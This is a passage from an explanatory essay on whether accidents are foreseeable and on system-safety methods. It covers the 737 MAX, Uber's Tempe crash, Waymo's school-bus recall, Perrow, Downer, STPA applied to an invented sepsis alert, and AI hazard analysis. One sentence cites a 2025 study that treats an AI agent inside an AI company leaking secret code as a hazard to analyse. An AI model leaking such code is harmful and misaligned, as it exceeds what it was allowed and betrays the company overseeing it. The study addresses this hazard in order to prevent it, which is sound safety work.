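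Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's failure to act on such warnings. They report that Boeing cited the good record of a similar system on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the two versions differed in important ways. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew had to deal with a system they had never heard of.

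After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond if the same problem occurred. In December 2018, it calculated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second MAX crashed three months after the calculation.

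### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. She was about 110 metres away, and the car could have stopped in about 28 metres at the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s². But the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time it changed the label. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

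The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms were common, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. Immediate full braking could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond.

Most of this happened because the software worked as designed. The operator was watching a video on her phone instead of monitoring the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

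City drivers know that people cross outside crosswalks. Psychologists had known for decades that people pay less attention when they supervise a machine that rarely needs them. Uber still reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. According to later press reports, a manager, Robbie Miller, emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that operators lacked proper training.

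Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had limited control over. The term describes part of the Tempe case, but the operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a taxi doing this. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year.

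In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Some of the cars had slowed or stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had installed an update by then, but the school district said at least five of the cases it recorded had happened after Waymo told it about software changes. The district recorded more cases in January 2026, and the NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

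Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they were hazards rather than accidents. The software did not meet the obvious requirement of obeying the law on school buses. Waymo, the regulators and the school district all knew about the problem while it was still happening. Waymo's first fix did not work well enough. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day until it solved the problem, but Waymo declined.

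| Case | Did the parts meet their specifications? | Who knew of the danger? | Why did the knowledge not prevent the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Sensors yes, software disputed | Engineers who tested the legs, and later reviewers | The software requirements omitted it, and reviewers accepted a mistaken assurance |
| 737 MAX | MCAS yes, sensors no | Some Boeing staff, and the FAA after the first crash | Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly, and the FAA relied on a warning to pilots |
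| Uber, Tempe | Software mostly yes, operator no | At least one manager knew of frequent accidents and poor training | Uber assessed risks poorly and relied on one operator |
| Waymo | No | Waymo, regulators and the school district | The first fix was inadequate, and the cars kept driving near schools |

### Perrow's normal accidents

In all four cases somebody knew something important beforehand. Charles Perrow thought that in some systems such knowledge would not always be possible. He developed his theory of unavoidable accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

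In Perrow's explanation, interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to step in. In a system with both, small failures can combine into an accident before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them likely, even if they are rare.

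The Mars lander fits this description fairly well. Unfolding the legs affected the engines through a record in the software, and the crash followed within seconds. But one line of code would have removed the connection, which is the kind of remedy Perrow's critics have in mind.

Dulac and colleagues think he was too pessimistic because he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. They agree that backups make a system more complex and can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material, or loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic controllers loosen these connections by keeping aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake.

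In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow's theory by comparing it with accident records. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks low on his scale but has a long history of deaths. They also quote Perrow's admission that he may have judged the complexity of some systems partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

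The nuclear weapons example is weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation shows only that the rate for the world's arsenals is probably below one in 20 years. The other comparisons are stronger objections. Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the particular design, not the industry, and engineers can usually choose how complex and tightly coupled a design is. They acknowledge that simpler designs are often less efficient, so there will be pressure to build complex, tightly coupled ones.

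The accident at Three Mile Island had been partly foreseen. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. In early 1978 an engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The presidential commission on the accident found that the warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

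### Downer's epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer has proposed another kind of accident that nobody could have been expected to foresee. In an epistemic accident, a system fails because engineers held a false belief that was reasonable on the evidence they had. His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243.

On 28 April 1988, a 19-year-old Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof tore off at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death. The pilots landed the aircraft, and the other 94 people on board survived.

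Boeing's engineers had expected the metal skin to crack eventually, so they fitted straps across it at short intervals. They believed a growing crack would turn aside when it reached a strap, opening a small flap of skin that would let the air out gradually. Tests supported this belief. But on the Aloha aircraft, tiny cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivets and joined into one long crack that the straps did not stop. The glue between the panels had also failed in places, which put more load on the rivets and let in moisture. Laboratory tests that reproduce decades of flights in a few months leave out the effects of decades of sea air.

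Downer's argument applies beyond this case, because engineers can never test a design in every condition it will meet. They have to judge which differences between the test and real use matter, and some of those judgements will be wrong even if everyone is careful and honest. Unlike Perrow's accidents, the ones that result can happen in something as simple as a sheet of metal. They are more likely in new designs, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. They can also happen again for the same reason until somebody corrects the mistaken belief, so investigating them is especially useful.

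The NTSB's report on the Aloha accident suggests that the danger was partly known beforehand. The board blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. Boeing had known for years that the glued joints could fail and had told airlines to inspect them. In 1987 the FAA had made inspections compulsory for only some of the joints that Boeing listed.

Both accounts can be right, because they concern different facts. The airline and the regulator knew that the joints could corrode and crack. The belief that a crack would open a harmless flap was false, and it probably made the inspections seem less urgent. Better maintenance could have saved this aircraft even if nobody had discovered that the belief was wrong. But Downer has good reason to think some accidents would happen even in a perfectly run organisation.

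### Did organisations ignore what they knew?

Kroll and colleagues argue that the dangers behind disasters such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were well known beforehand, and that people failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They think the common view of such disasters as freak accidents is mistaken.

*Challenger* broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had repeatedly warned against launching at low temperatures, but NASA and the contractor were under pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the accident partly to the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault because it has not yet done visible harm. More recently, a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. Staff changed the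 assumptions in the risk model, and about two and a half years later losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

The paper's explanations fall into a few groups. Information stays with one team, as the facts about the lander's legs did. Managers reward growth or on-time delivery, and staff hide bad news. Designers leave hard decisions to an operator, who then gets the blame. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) similarly finds that the technical causes of accidents usually differ, but the organisations involved behave in similar ways.

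If Kroll and colleagues are right, organisations often limit prediction more than formal models do. The Mars lander and Boeing cases support this, because both models were wrong about facts that the modellers' colleagues already had. A model checker could easily have found the fault in the lander's touchdown logic if somebody had included the legs' false signals in the model. Boeing could have replaced the four seconds in its safety assessment with the ten seconds from its own simulator.

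Their argument has two weaknesses. They chose their disasters as "salient examples", so the paper does not show how often people knew of the danger before accidents in general. They also accept, following Perrow, that working parts can interact in unforeseen ways, and that designers would probably have changed a system had they foreseen its failure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dangers were well known, unless the people who knew did not make the design decisions. Perrow thought Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* had more ordinary causes and did not count them as normal accidents, so they are poor evidence against his theory. The Three Mile Island memo is better evidence, because he built the theory on that accident.

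Letting staff raise concerns may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw it as a formality. They think it matters more whether an organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of warning will be decisive. Some internet companies do this for reliability by setting a limit on how much a service may fail and delaying new features if it fails more than that. Managers can overrule the limit, but they must then explain why in a written review.

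### Hindsight and the choice of famous cases

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, a tendency called hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them the result. Whichever result he gave them, they rated it as more likely than people who had not been told did. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the result.

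Dobbe notes that hindsight tends to make accident investigations concentrate on what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense to her at the time. It can also affect how investigators read old documents. The Boeing engineer's 2015 email predates the crashes, but it was one question among many thousands, and nobody reading it that day knew it would turn out to be the important one.

According to Dulac and colleagues, the space shuttle had over 4,000 types of component whose failure could destroy it, some of them with a backup, and at any time over 3,000 waivers allowed flights despite unresolved problems. After an accident, investigators could probably find a document showing that NASA knew about the cause, but they could also have found similar documents about thousands of problems that never caused an accident. NASA's difficulty was deciding which problems to fix first.

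In a big organisation, it is also likely that somebody worried about almost any given danger. Suppose that 10,000 people work on an aircraft, and that each has only a one in 1,000 chance of having written down a particular concern. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them did is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

"Somebody knew" would then be true after nearly every accident, and would say little about whether the organisation was unusually careless.

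Studying only accidents creates another problem, which also weakens Rasmussen's claim about cost-cutting. Suppose that managers overrule a written safety warning in 900 of 1,000 projects, and that 1% of projects have an accident whether or not a warning was overruled. About nine of the ten accidents will follow an overruled warning. Someone who reads only the ten accident reports may conclude that overruling warnings causes accidents, although in this example it makes no difference.

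Warnings that people heed also tend to disappear from the record. If NASA's heaters had saved the Mars lander, the cold engine would be an obscure detail of a successful mission. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often organisations ignore warnings. Accident reports can establish what happened and who knew what, and when, but they cannot by themselves show how many similar warnings were false alarms or how often similar organisations acted in time.

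The record can also understate what people knew before an accident. People often mention a danger to a colleague without writing it down, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reasons not to volunteer what it knew. Investigators who stop at the operator's mistake may never discover that managers had a warning.

### Three meanings of "foreseeable"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different claims:

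- **Foreseeable in principle.** Somebody with the knowledge and methods of the time could have worked out that the accident might happen.
- **Foreseen by someone.** At least one person did work it out.
- **Foreseen by those who could act.** People with the authority to prevent the accident knew about the danger and understood it.

The radar echo from the moon at Thule and the slow braking at Warsaw were foreseeable in principle, since both follow from well-known physics. That does not show that anyone had thought of them, which is a stronger claim.

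At Three Mile Island, an engineer foresaw the operators' mistake, but his warning never reached them. The 737 MAX moved from the second group to the third. Before the first crash, the knowledge was scattered among Boeing's staff, and how much senior managers understood is debatable. After that crash, the FAA had an estimate of the danger and the power to ground the aircraft. Waymo's recall also belongs in the third group. The Mars lander is harder to place because its reviewers had thought of the failure and had the authority to act, but wrongly believed the software would prevent it.

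Whether the Aloha accident was foreseen depends on how we describe it. People who could act had foreseen that the joints might fail, but as far as Downer's account goes, nobody had foreseen that the straps would fail to stop the crack.

Each group needs a different remedy. When a danger is foreseeable but nobody has foreseen it, a more systematic search may find it. When one engineer has foreseen it, the organisation needs a way to get her warning to the people in charge. When the people in charge already know, they may need stronger incentives to act, or a regulator who can overrule them. None of these remedies helps with a danger that nobody could have foreseen. People then have to rely on emergency measures that work whatever the cause. When the roof came off the Aloha flight, the passengers were still wearing their seat belts, which held them in their seats even though nobody had fitted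 the belts for that kind of accident.

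## How does system safety look for foreseeable accidents?

System safety began as a way to search for dangers systematically, after American missiles kept exploding.

In the 1950s, when the US Air Force was developing the Atlas and Titan ballistic missiles, nobody was responsible for the safety of a whole missile. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own part, so problems between parts often went unnoticed. According to Leveson, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. The Air Force had usually blamed its accidents on pilots, but the missiles had no pilots, and investigators traced many of the losses to faults in design, operations and management.

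The Minuteman missile was the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety programme. NASA set up a similar programme after a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts in 1967. System safety engineers start looking for hazards before the design is finished. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70% to 90% of the decisions that affect safety while they are still settling the concept, the requirements and the overall structure.

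### Starting from the losses

A hospital that tried to prevent accidents by listing everything that might go wrong would soon have an unmanageable list, because many accidents need two or three mishaps together. If staff can think of 60 mishaps, such as a flat battery or a misread label, there are 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible sets of three.

System safety analysts first ask which losses people want to avoid, and then which states of the system, called hazards, lead to those losses. There are far fewer hazards than causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practitioners, recommend listing no more than seven to ten. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* examines a form of radiotherapy that adapts during treatment, and it lists four losses and twelve hazards, some of which are subdivisions of others. One hazard is that the wrong patient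 gets treated. This covers two patients with the same name, a mislabelled file, and a deaf patient who nods when a nurse calls somebody else. Staff can guard against all three by checking every patient's photograph.

Most of the work in a hazard analysis is looking for possible causes of accidents. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed in the 2000s, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts look for parts that might break and also for commands from people, software or organisations that would make the system dangerous.

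Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington State, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Customers took the cars on ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

### STPA on a sepsis alert

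In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Suppose that a hospital installs software that reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and test results from the electronic record. When the software calculates a high risk of sepsis, it sends an alert to a nurse's phone. (The hospital and its rules are invented.)

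STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts name the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints. This hospital wants to avoid two losses. One is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm, and the other is that antibiotics stop working because bacteria have become resistant. The analysts find three hazards and turn each one round to get a constraint:

| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
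| A patient with sepsis goes untreated for more than an hour | Every patient with sepsis must get treatment within an hour |
| A patient without sepsis stays on strong antibiotics for more than two days | Patients without sepsis must come off these drugs within two days |
| A patient with another emergency cannot get a nurse | A nurse must be free for other emergencies at all times |

None of the hazards mentions a dead phone or a software error, because those are causes. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write causes into the hazards tend to overlook less obvious causes later.

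The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. In this one, a committee of doctors is at the top. It sets the risk score that triggers an alert and receives a monthly report. The software is below the committee and tells nurses to examine patients. The nurses examine them and call doctors, who order treatment. Measurements and notes go back up through the electronic record. Each person or program acts on a picture of the situation, called a process model, which may be wrong.

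Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a problem. The committee's monthly report counts the alerts but not the patients with sepsis who never triggered one, so the committee can't tell whether it has set the score too high.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous. There are four possibilities:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the alert | Resulting hazard |
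|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The software sends no alert when a patient has untreated sepsis | Sepsis goes untreated |
| Somebody gives it | The software sends an alert about a patient without sepsis while the ward's only nurse is resuscitating someone | Another emergency waits |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software sends the alert two hours after the patient develops sepsis | Sepsis goes untreated |
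| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software stops repeating the alert before anyone has examined the patient | Sepsis goes untreated |

The analysts turn each of these into a rule for the software, such as that it must keep repeating an alert until somebody has examined the patient. They then do the same for the commands that nurses, doctors and the committee give. They assume the worst case throughout, so they keep a dangerous command on the list even if it is unlikely or another safeguard would probably catch it.

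The fourth step is to look for causes. Why might the software stop repeating an alert too soon? A server could crash, but the following could also happen:

1. The designers need a sign that a nurse has responded, and they choose the opening of the patient's record.
2. At three in the morning, the software sends an alert. The nurse is busy with another patient and decides to go when the phone next buzzes.
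3. A pharmacist in another building opens the record to check the next day's prescriptions.
4. The software takes this as a response and stops the alert.
5. The phone stays silent, so the nurse assumes that a colleague has gone instead.

Nothing has broken, and the pharmacist and the software both did what they were supposed to. The fault lies in the domain assumption that whoever opens the record is responding to the alert. The designers can instead make the alert repeat until a nurse records an examination. The analysts then have to examine the new design, because a nurse tired of the buzzing might record the examination before doing it.

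Analysts also ask why a correct command might have no effect. For example, a nurse may ignore a timely alert because the last nineteen were false. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis. It considers possible causes such as misleading explanations from the software and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

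### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Engineers had two main methods before STPA, and both are still common. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts one by one and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed for the Minuteman, they start from an unwanted event and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it.

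An FMEA of the sepsis alert would include the nurse's phone and the server but would probably miss the pharmacist, because no part fails in that case. A fault tree would start from "a patient with sepsis goes untreated", and a good analyst might add a branch for an alert that stops by mistake, though the method wouldn't specifically prompt her to.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods did and many more, in much less time. They are promoting their own method, and they only refer readers to workshop presentations for details.

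Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, provide more independent evidence. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system and wrote safety requirements for it. Each group used a different method for each system, and together the groups tried every method on every system.

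| Method | Share of the requirements | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it saves time. Per minute of work, it produced only about 10% more requirements than FMEA. However, each task had a two-hour limit, so some STPA groups may have run out of time.

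The shares in the second column add up to exactly 100%, which suggests they are shares of everything the students wrote down, not of a known list of real dangers. The experiment therefore measured how much each method prompted people to write, and a longer list doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. The experiment was also small, with three group results for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. Professionals who have used fault trees for twenty years might do much better with them.

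A more convincing test would be to give analysts the design of a system that later had an accident, without mentioning the accident, and see which method leads them to the cause. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such cases only STPA did so, but they give no details. In their worked example on aircraft brakes, they list a wet runway and a crosswind landing as reasons the computers might not register a touchdown, the same conditions that delayed braking at Warsaw in 1993. But the handbook dates from 2018 and describes an accident like Warsaw's in its introduction, so the example can't show that STPA would have found the problem beforehand.

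Many analysts combine methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA. Six studies used STPA. Combining methods is sensible because an STPA team that concentrates on commands could easily neglect a worn cable.

### Public services and AI

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who use or supervise machine learning in government, to find out which dangers they already had in mind. The interviewees talked about unclear responsibilities, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and complicated systems.

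One interview included a case much like the pharmacist's. A citizen kept suffering from wrong decisions, and nobody could explain why until all the organisations involved met. They discovered that the organisation receiving certain data interpreted it differently from the organisation supplying it.

The interviewees didn't mention stating safety goals and constraints explicitly, designing a control structure for the whole system, or the tendency of systems to become riskier over time, all of which are considered essential in system safety. Delfos and colleagues conclude that these deserve more attention. But they asked only general questions about risks and remedies, so an interviewee who didn't mention safety constraints may still have had some. The study also doesn't test whether using system safety would have led to fewer wrong decisions.

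Others have applied the methods to particular systems. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* examines a model that a major Dutch city had used to detect welfare fraud, and identifies five types of hazard that introducing it could have created. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon tried STPA on three kinds of AI: a simple statistical model, a system that learns by trial and error, and a generative model of the kind behind chatbots. They found that the steps could be used with a few adaptations.

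*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers the danger that an AI agent running experiments inside an AI company could leak the secret code it works with. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards would prevent this. The paper uses STPA to look for causes of a leak that such an argument should cover.

These papers all show that people can carry out the analysis on AI systems. But a sceptical hospital manager would want to see accidents compared between organisations that used it and organisations that didn't, and none of the papers makes that comparison.

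### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers that arise because a working system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't detect a cyclist against low sun. It also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics.

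ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk, and the car stops | The developers have found that low sun hides cyclists from the camera |
| **Unknown** | The car copes with a fallen branch, which nobody has tested | A scenario that nobody has considered, in which the car will hit someone |

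The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers deal with a known hazard by changing the design or restricting where and when the car may drive itself. To find unknown ones, they use hazard analysis, random simulations and long test drives. An annex to the standard explains how to use STPA for this.

Discovering a hazardous scenario doesn't make the car safer until somebody fixes the problem, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed. An "unknown" scenario is one the developers don't know about, though other drivers may know it well.

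Developers can't count the scenarios they don't know about, but they can estimate how often they will meet new ones. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised a suitable method while breaking codes in the Second World War. If test cars have met n unusual situations, and s kinds of situation have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly

s / n

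If test cars met 2,000 unusual situations, and 40 kinds occurred only once, then an estimated 2% of future unusual situations will be of a new kind (40 divided by 2,000). A large fleet that meets 500 unusual situations a day would therefore meet about ten that are of a kind the test cars never met. The estimate assumes that the fleet drives in the same conditions as the test cars. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new situations will be, and one in ten thousand of them might kill someone.

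### Can a hazard analysis be complete?

STPA also relies on a model, the control structure, which leaves things out. In the sepsis example, the second step omits the pharmacist. The method prompts the analysts to ask how the software could wrongly conclude that a nurse has responded. To answer, they need to know that pharmacists open records at night, and they would probably learn this only by talking to a pharmacist.

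Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe command are "provably complete". This is plausible, because a command can be missing, wrong in itself, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and it is hard to think of a fifth type. But the analysts must also think of the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous, and the causes. No proof covers those, so the final list can have gaps even if every box in the table is filled.

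Dobbe partly concedes this. In his 2022 chapter he warns readers not to treat system safety's tools as a "comprehensive fix" for AI, and says the tools need formalisation and modelling of their own. He is more concerned about power than logic, because whoever draws the model decides whose losses count, so he wants the people at risk to take part. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, a list of losses written only by the tax administration might have included money paid to fraudsters but not the ruin of innocent families.

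Results also depend on who does the analysis. Suppose two teams analyse the sepsis alert separately. One finds 40 causes and the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it may have found about half of everything. That gives an estimated total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different causes, and there are probably about ten more that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It underestimates the total if some causes are harder to find than others, because both teams tend to miss the same ones, like the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Agreement between two teams of software engineers is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, and nurses who work nights would be a better second team for the sepsis alert.

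AI could reduce the work of repeating an analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says that the labour STPA requires, rather than any lack of value, limits its use. The paper presents a tool that uses language models to help with the analysis, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in that second analysis include the language model, a voting system and the engineer on call. Voting can remove random mistakes, but several runs of similar models will probably overlook some of the same things, as programmers do.

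A long list of causes is also hard to prioritise, because STPA doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the causes by the losses they lead to, but in the sepsis example most can lead to a patient's death, so the ranking hardly narrows the list. A hospital that can fix only ten of 200 problems needs some idea of which are common. Leveson thinks rough judgements of likelihood are usually enough at the design stage, and for causes that people can measure, such as flat batteries, probabilistic risk assessment can give better figures.

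These objections rule out treating a finished STPA as proof of safety, but they are weaker as reasons not to do one. A hospital that finds 50 of 60 causes can still prevent accidents that it would otherwise have discovered only after patients were harmed. Analysts can also add to the list after near misses.

### What if an AI system has no fixed use?

The sepsis software's losses and hazards fit in a short table because it has one job. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, may help one customer with a poem and another with a chemical plant. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The argument has two main parts.

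Safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting. Engineers have to state the system's safety goals and then work out what those goals require of each component. If they don't know what the system will be, they can't derive requirements for the model, so a claim that the model is safe has no clear meaning. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can filter its answers, but Dobbe says these measures alone improve only the model's reliability.

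The second part concerns what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so engineers can keep adding features until nobody understands the result. She thinks the worst problems arise when nobody knows what a program should do or must not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers can't explain how a large model works inside. For many safety-critical purposes, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

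Those who apply hazard analysis to general-purpose AI in effect disagree. STPA starts from losses, and some losses are unacceptable whatever the model is for. A developer can list helping someone build a chemical weapon as a hazard, for example, without knowing who the customers are. Analysts can also examine a single use, as the 2025 study did with an agent inside an AI company. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as Dobbe quotes it, says that system safety for general-purpose AI should include organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software, so it evidently treats the discipline as applicable to such systems.

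One of Dobbe's examples also counts against the strongest reading of his conclusion. He points out that aviation safely uses AI weather forecasts even though they are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A general-purpose model could likewise be an unreliable part of a safe system. Dobbe might well accept this, since his claim is about models considered apart from any particular setting, and he contributed to the study that applied STPA to a generative model.

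The disagreement matters most when a model can do many things within one setting. Suppose the hospital replaces its sepsis software with a general-purpose model that reads the whole record. If the model can only choose whether to send an alert, the table of four unsafe commands still applies, and the analysts don't need to know how the model reaches its decision. If nurses can also ask it questions, "reply" becomes one of its commands, and a reply can contain anything. The analysts can still rule out some replies, such as recommending a dose above the legal maximum, but they can't list every circumstance in which a piece of advice would be dangerous. The hospital can keep the analysis manageable by restricting the model to alerts, but it then loses much of the benefit of a general-purpose model.

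## How can the effects of unforeseen accidents be limited?

Designers can limit the harm from accidents whose causes their hazard analysis missed. Lifeboats, an example from Dulac and colleagues, help passengers whether the ship hits a rock, catches fire or takes in water through a door that somebody forgot to close.

The argument depends on a condition. A measure that acts on a hazard or its consequences works whatever the cause, provided that the cause doesn't also disable the measure. Lifeboats, for example, are hard to launch from a ship that leans steeply to one side. Suppose that the launching gear works 98% of the time on an upright ship and 50% of the time on a leaning one, and that one sinking ship in ten leans. (These figures are invented.) The gear then works in

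0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 93%

of sinkings. Crews who practise only on upright ships would expect it to fail 2% of the time, but in real sinkings it fails about 7% of the time.

A safety measure can cause an accident. In July 1915 the passenger ship *Eastland* rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The ship was already top-heavy, and its owners had made it less stable by adding lifeboats and rafts as rules grew stricter after the *Titanic* disaster. In 1966 a part added for safety at the Fermi reactor in Michigan blocked the coolant and caused an accident. Engineers therefore need to analyse the hazards of their safety measures too.

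### Measures that work for many causes

Limiting the damage is the last resort in system safety. Leveson's *Safety-III* gives the example of hospital patients with separate tubes for drugs, oxygen and liquid food. Connecting the wrong tube can kill. The best solution is to give each kind of tube a connector that doesn't fit the others. If that costs too much, training and rules can make mistakes less common. Staff also need a way to notice a wrong connection and reverse it before it does serious harm. Leveson thinks the safest design usually combines prevention with a way to recover.

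Designers have several ways to limit harm without knowing its cause:

| Measure | Example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Looser coupling | Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits what passes between them | A fault in a computer that all the sectors share |
| Margin | A flight-data system stores the next four hours of flights | A repair that takes six hours |
| Interlock | A mechanical limiter keeps a centrifuge below a dangerous speed | Damage to the limiter |
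| Safe fallback state | A drug pump stops if a blood test gives an unexpected result | A patient who can't survive without the drug |
| Containment | A laboratory keeps a virus in a sealed room | A leak that nobody detects |
| Monitoring with power to stop | A supervisor watches a chemical plant and can shut it down | A power cut that turns off her instruments |
| Staged release | A company updates 500 devices before the rest | A fault that appears only later |
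| Incident reporting | Nurses report near misses | Fear of punishment |

Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a centrifuge with a speed limiter. The limiter works whether the command to speed up comes from a programming mistake or an attacker, so its designer doesn't have to know how attackers might get in.

People can act as a safeguard only if the design lets them. They need to find out that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of acting on it. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basements. The operators were highly trained, but they lost most of their instruments and their means of cooling the reactors. (Leveson writes that the flood prevented them from stopping the nuclear reaction, but the reactors had already shut down automatically after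 the earthquake. The fuel still needed cooling.)

### Releasing a system in stages

Suppose that a company wants to update the software in 100,000 drug pumps in patients' homes. (The figures are again invented.) If the update is faulty, the average number of patients it harms before the company withdraws it is at most

units in service × harm rate × time to detection and recall

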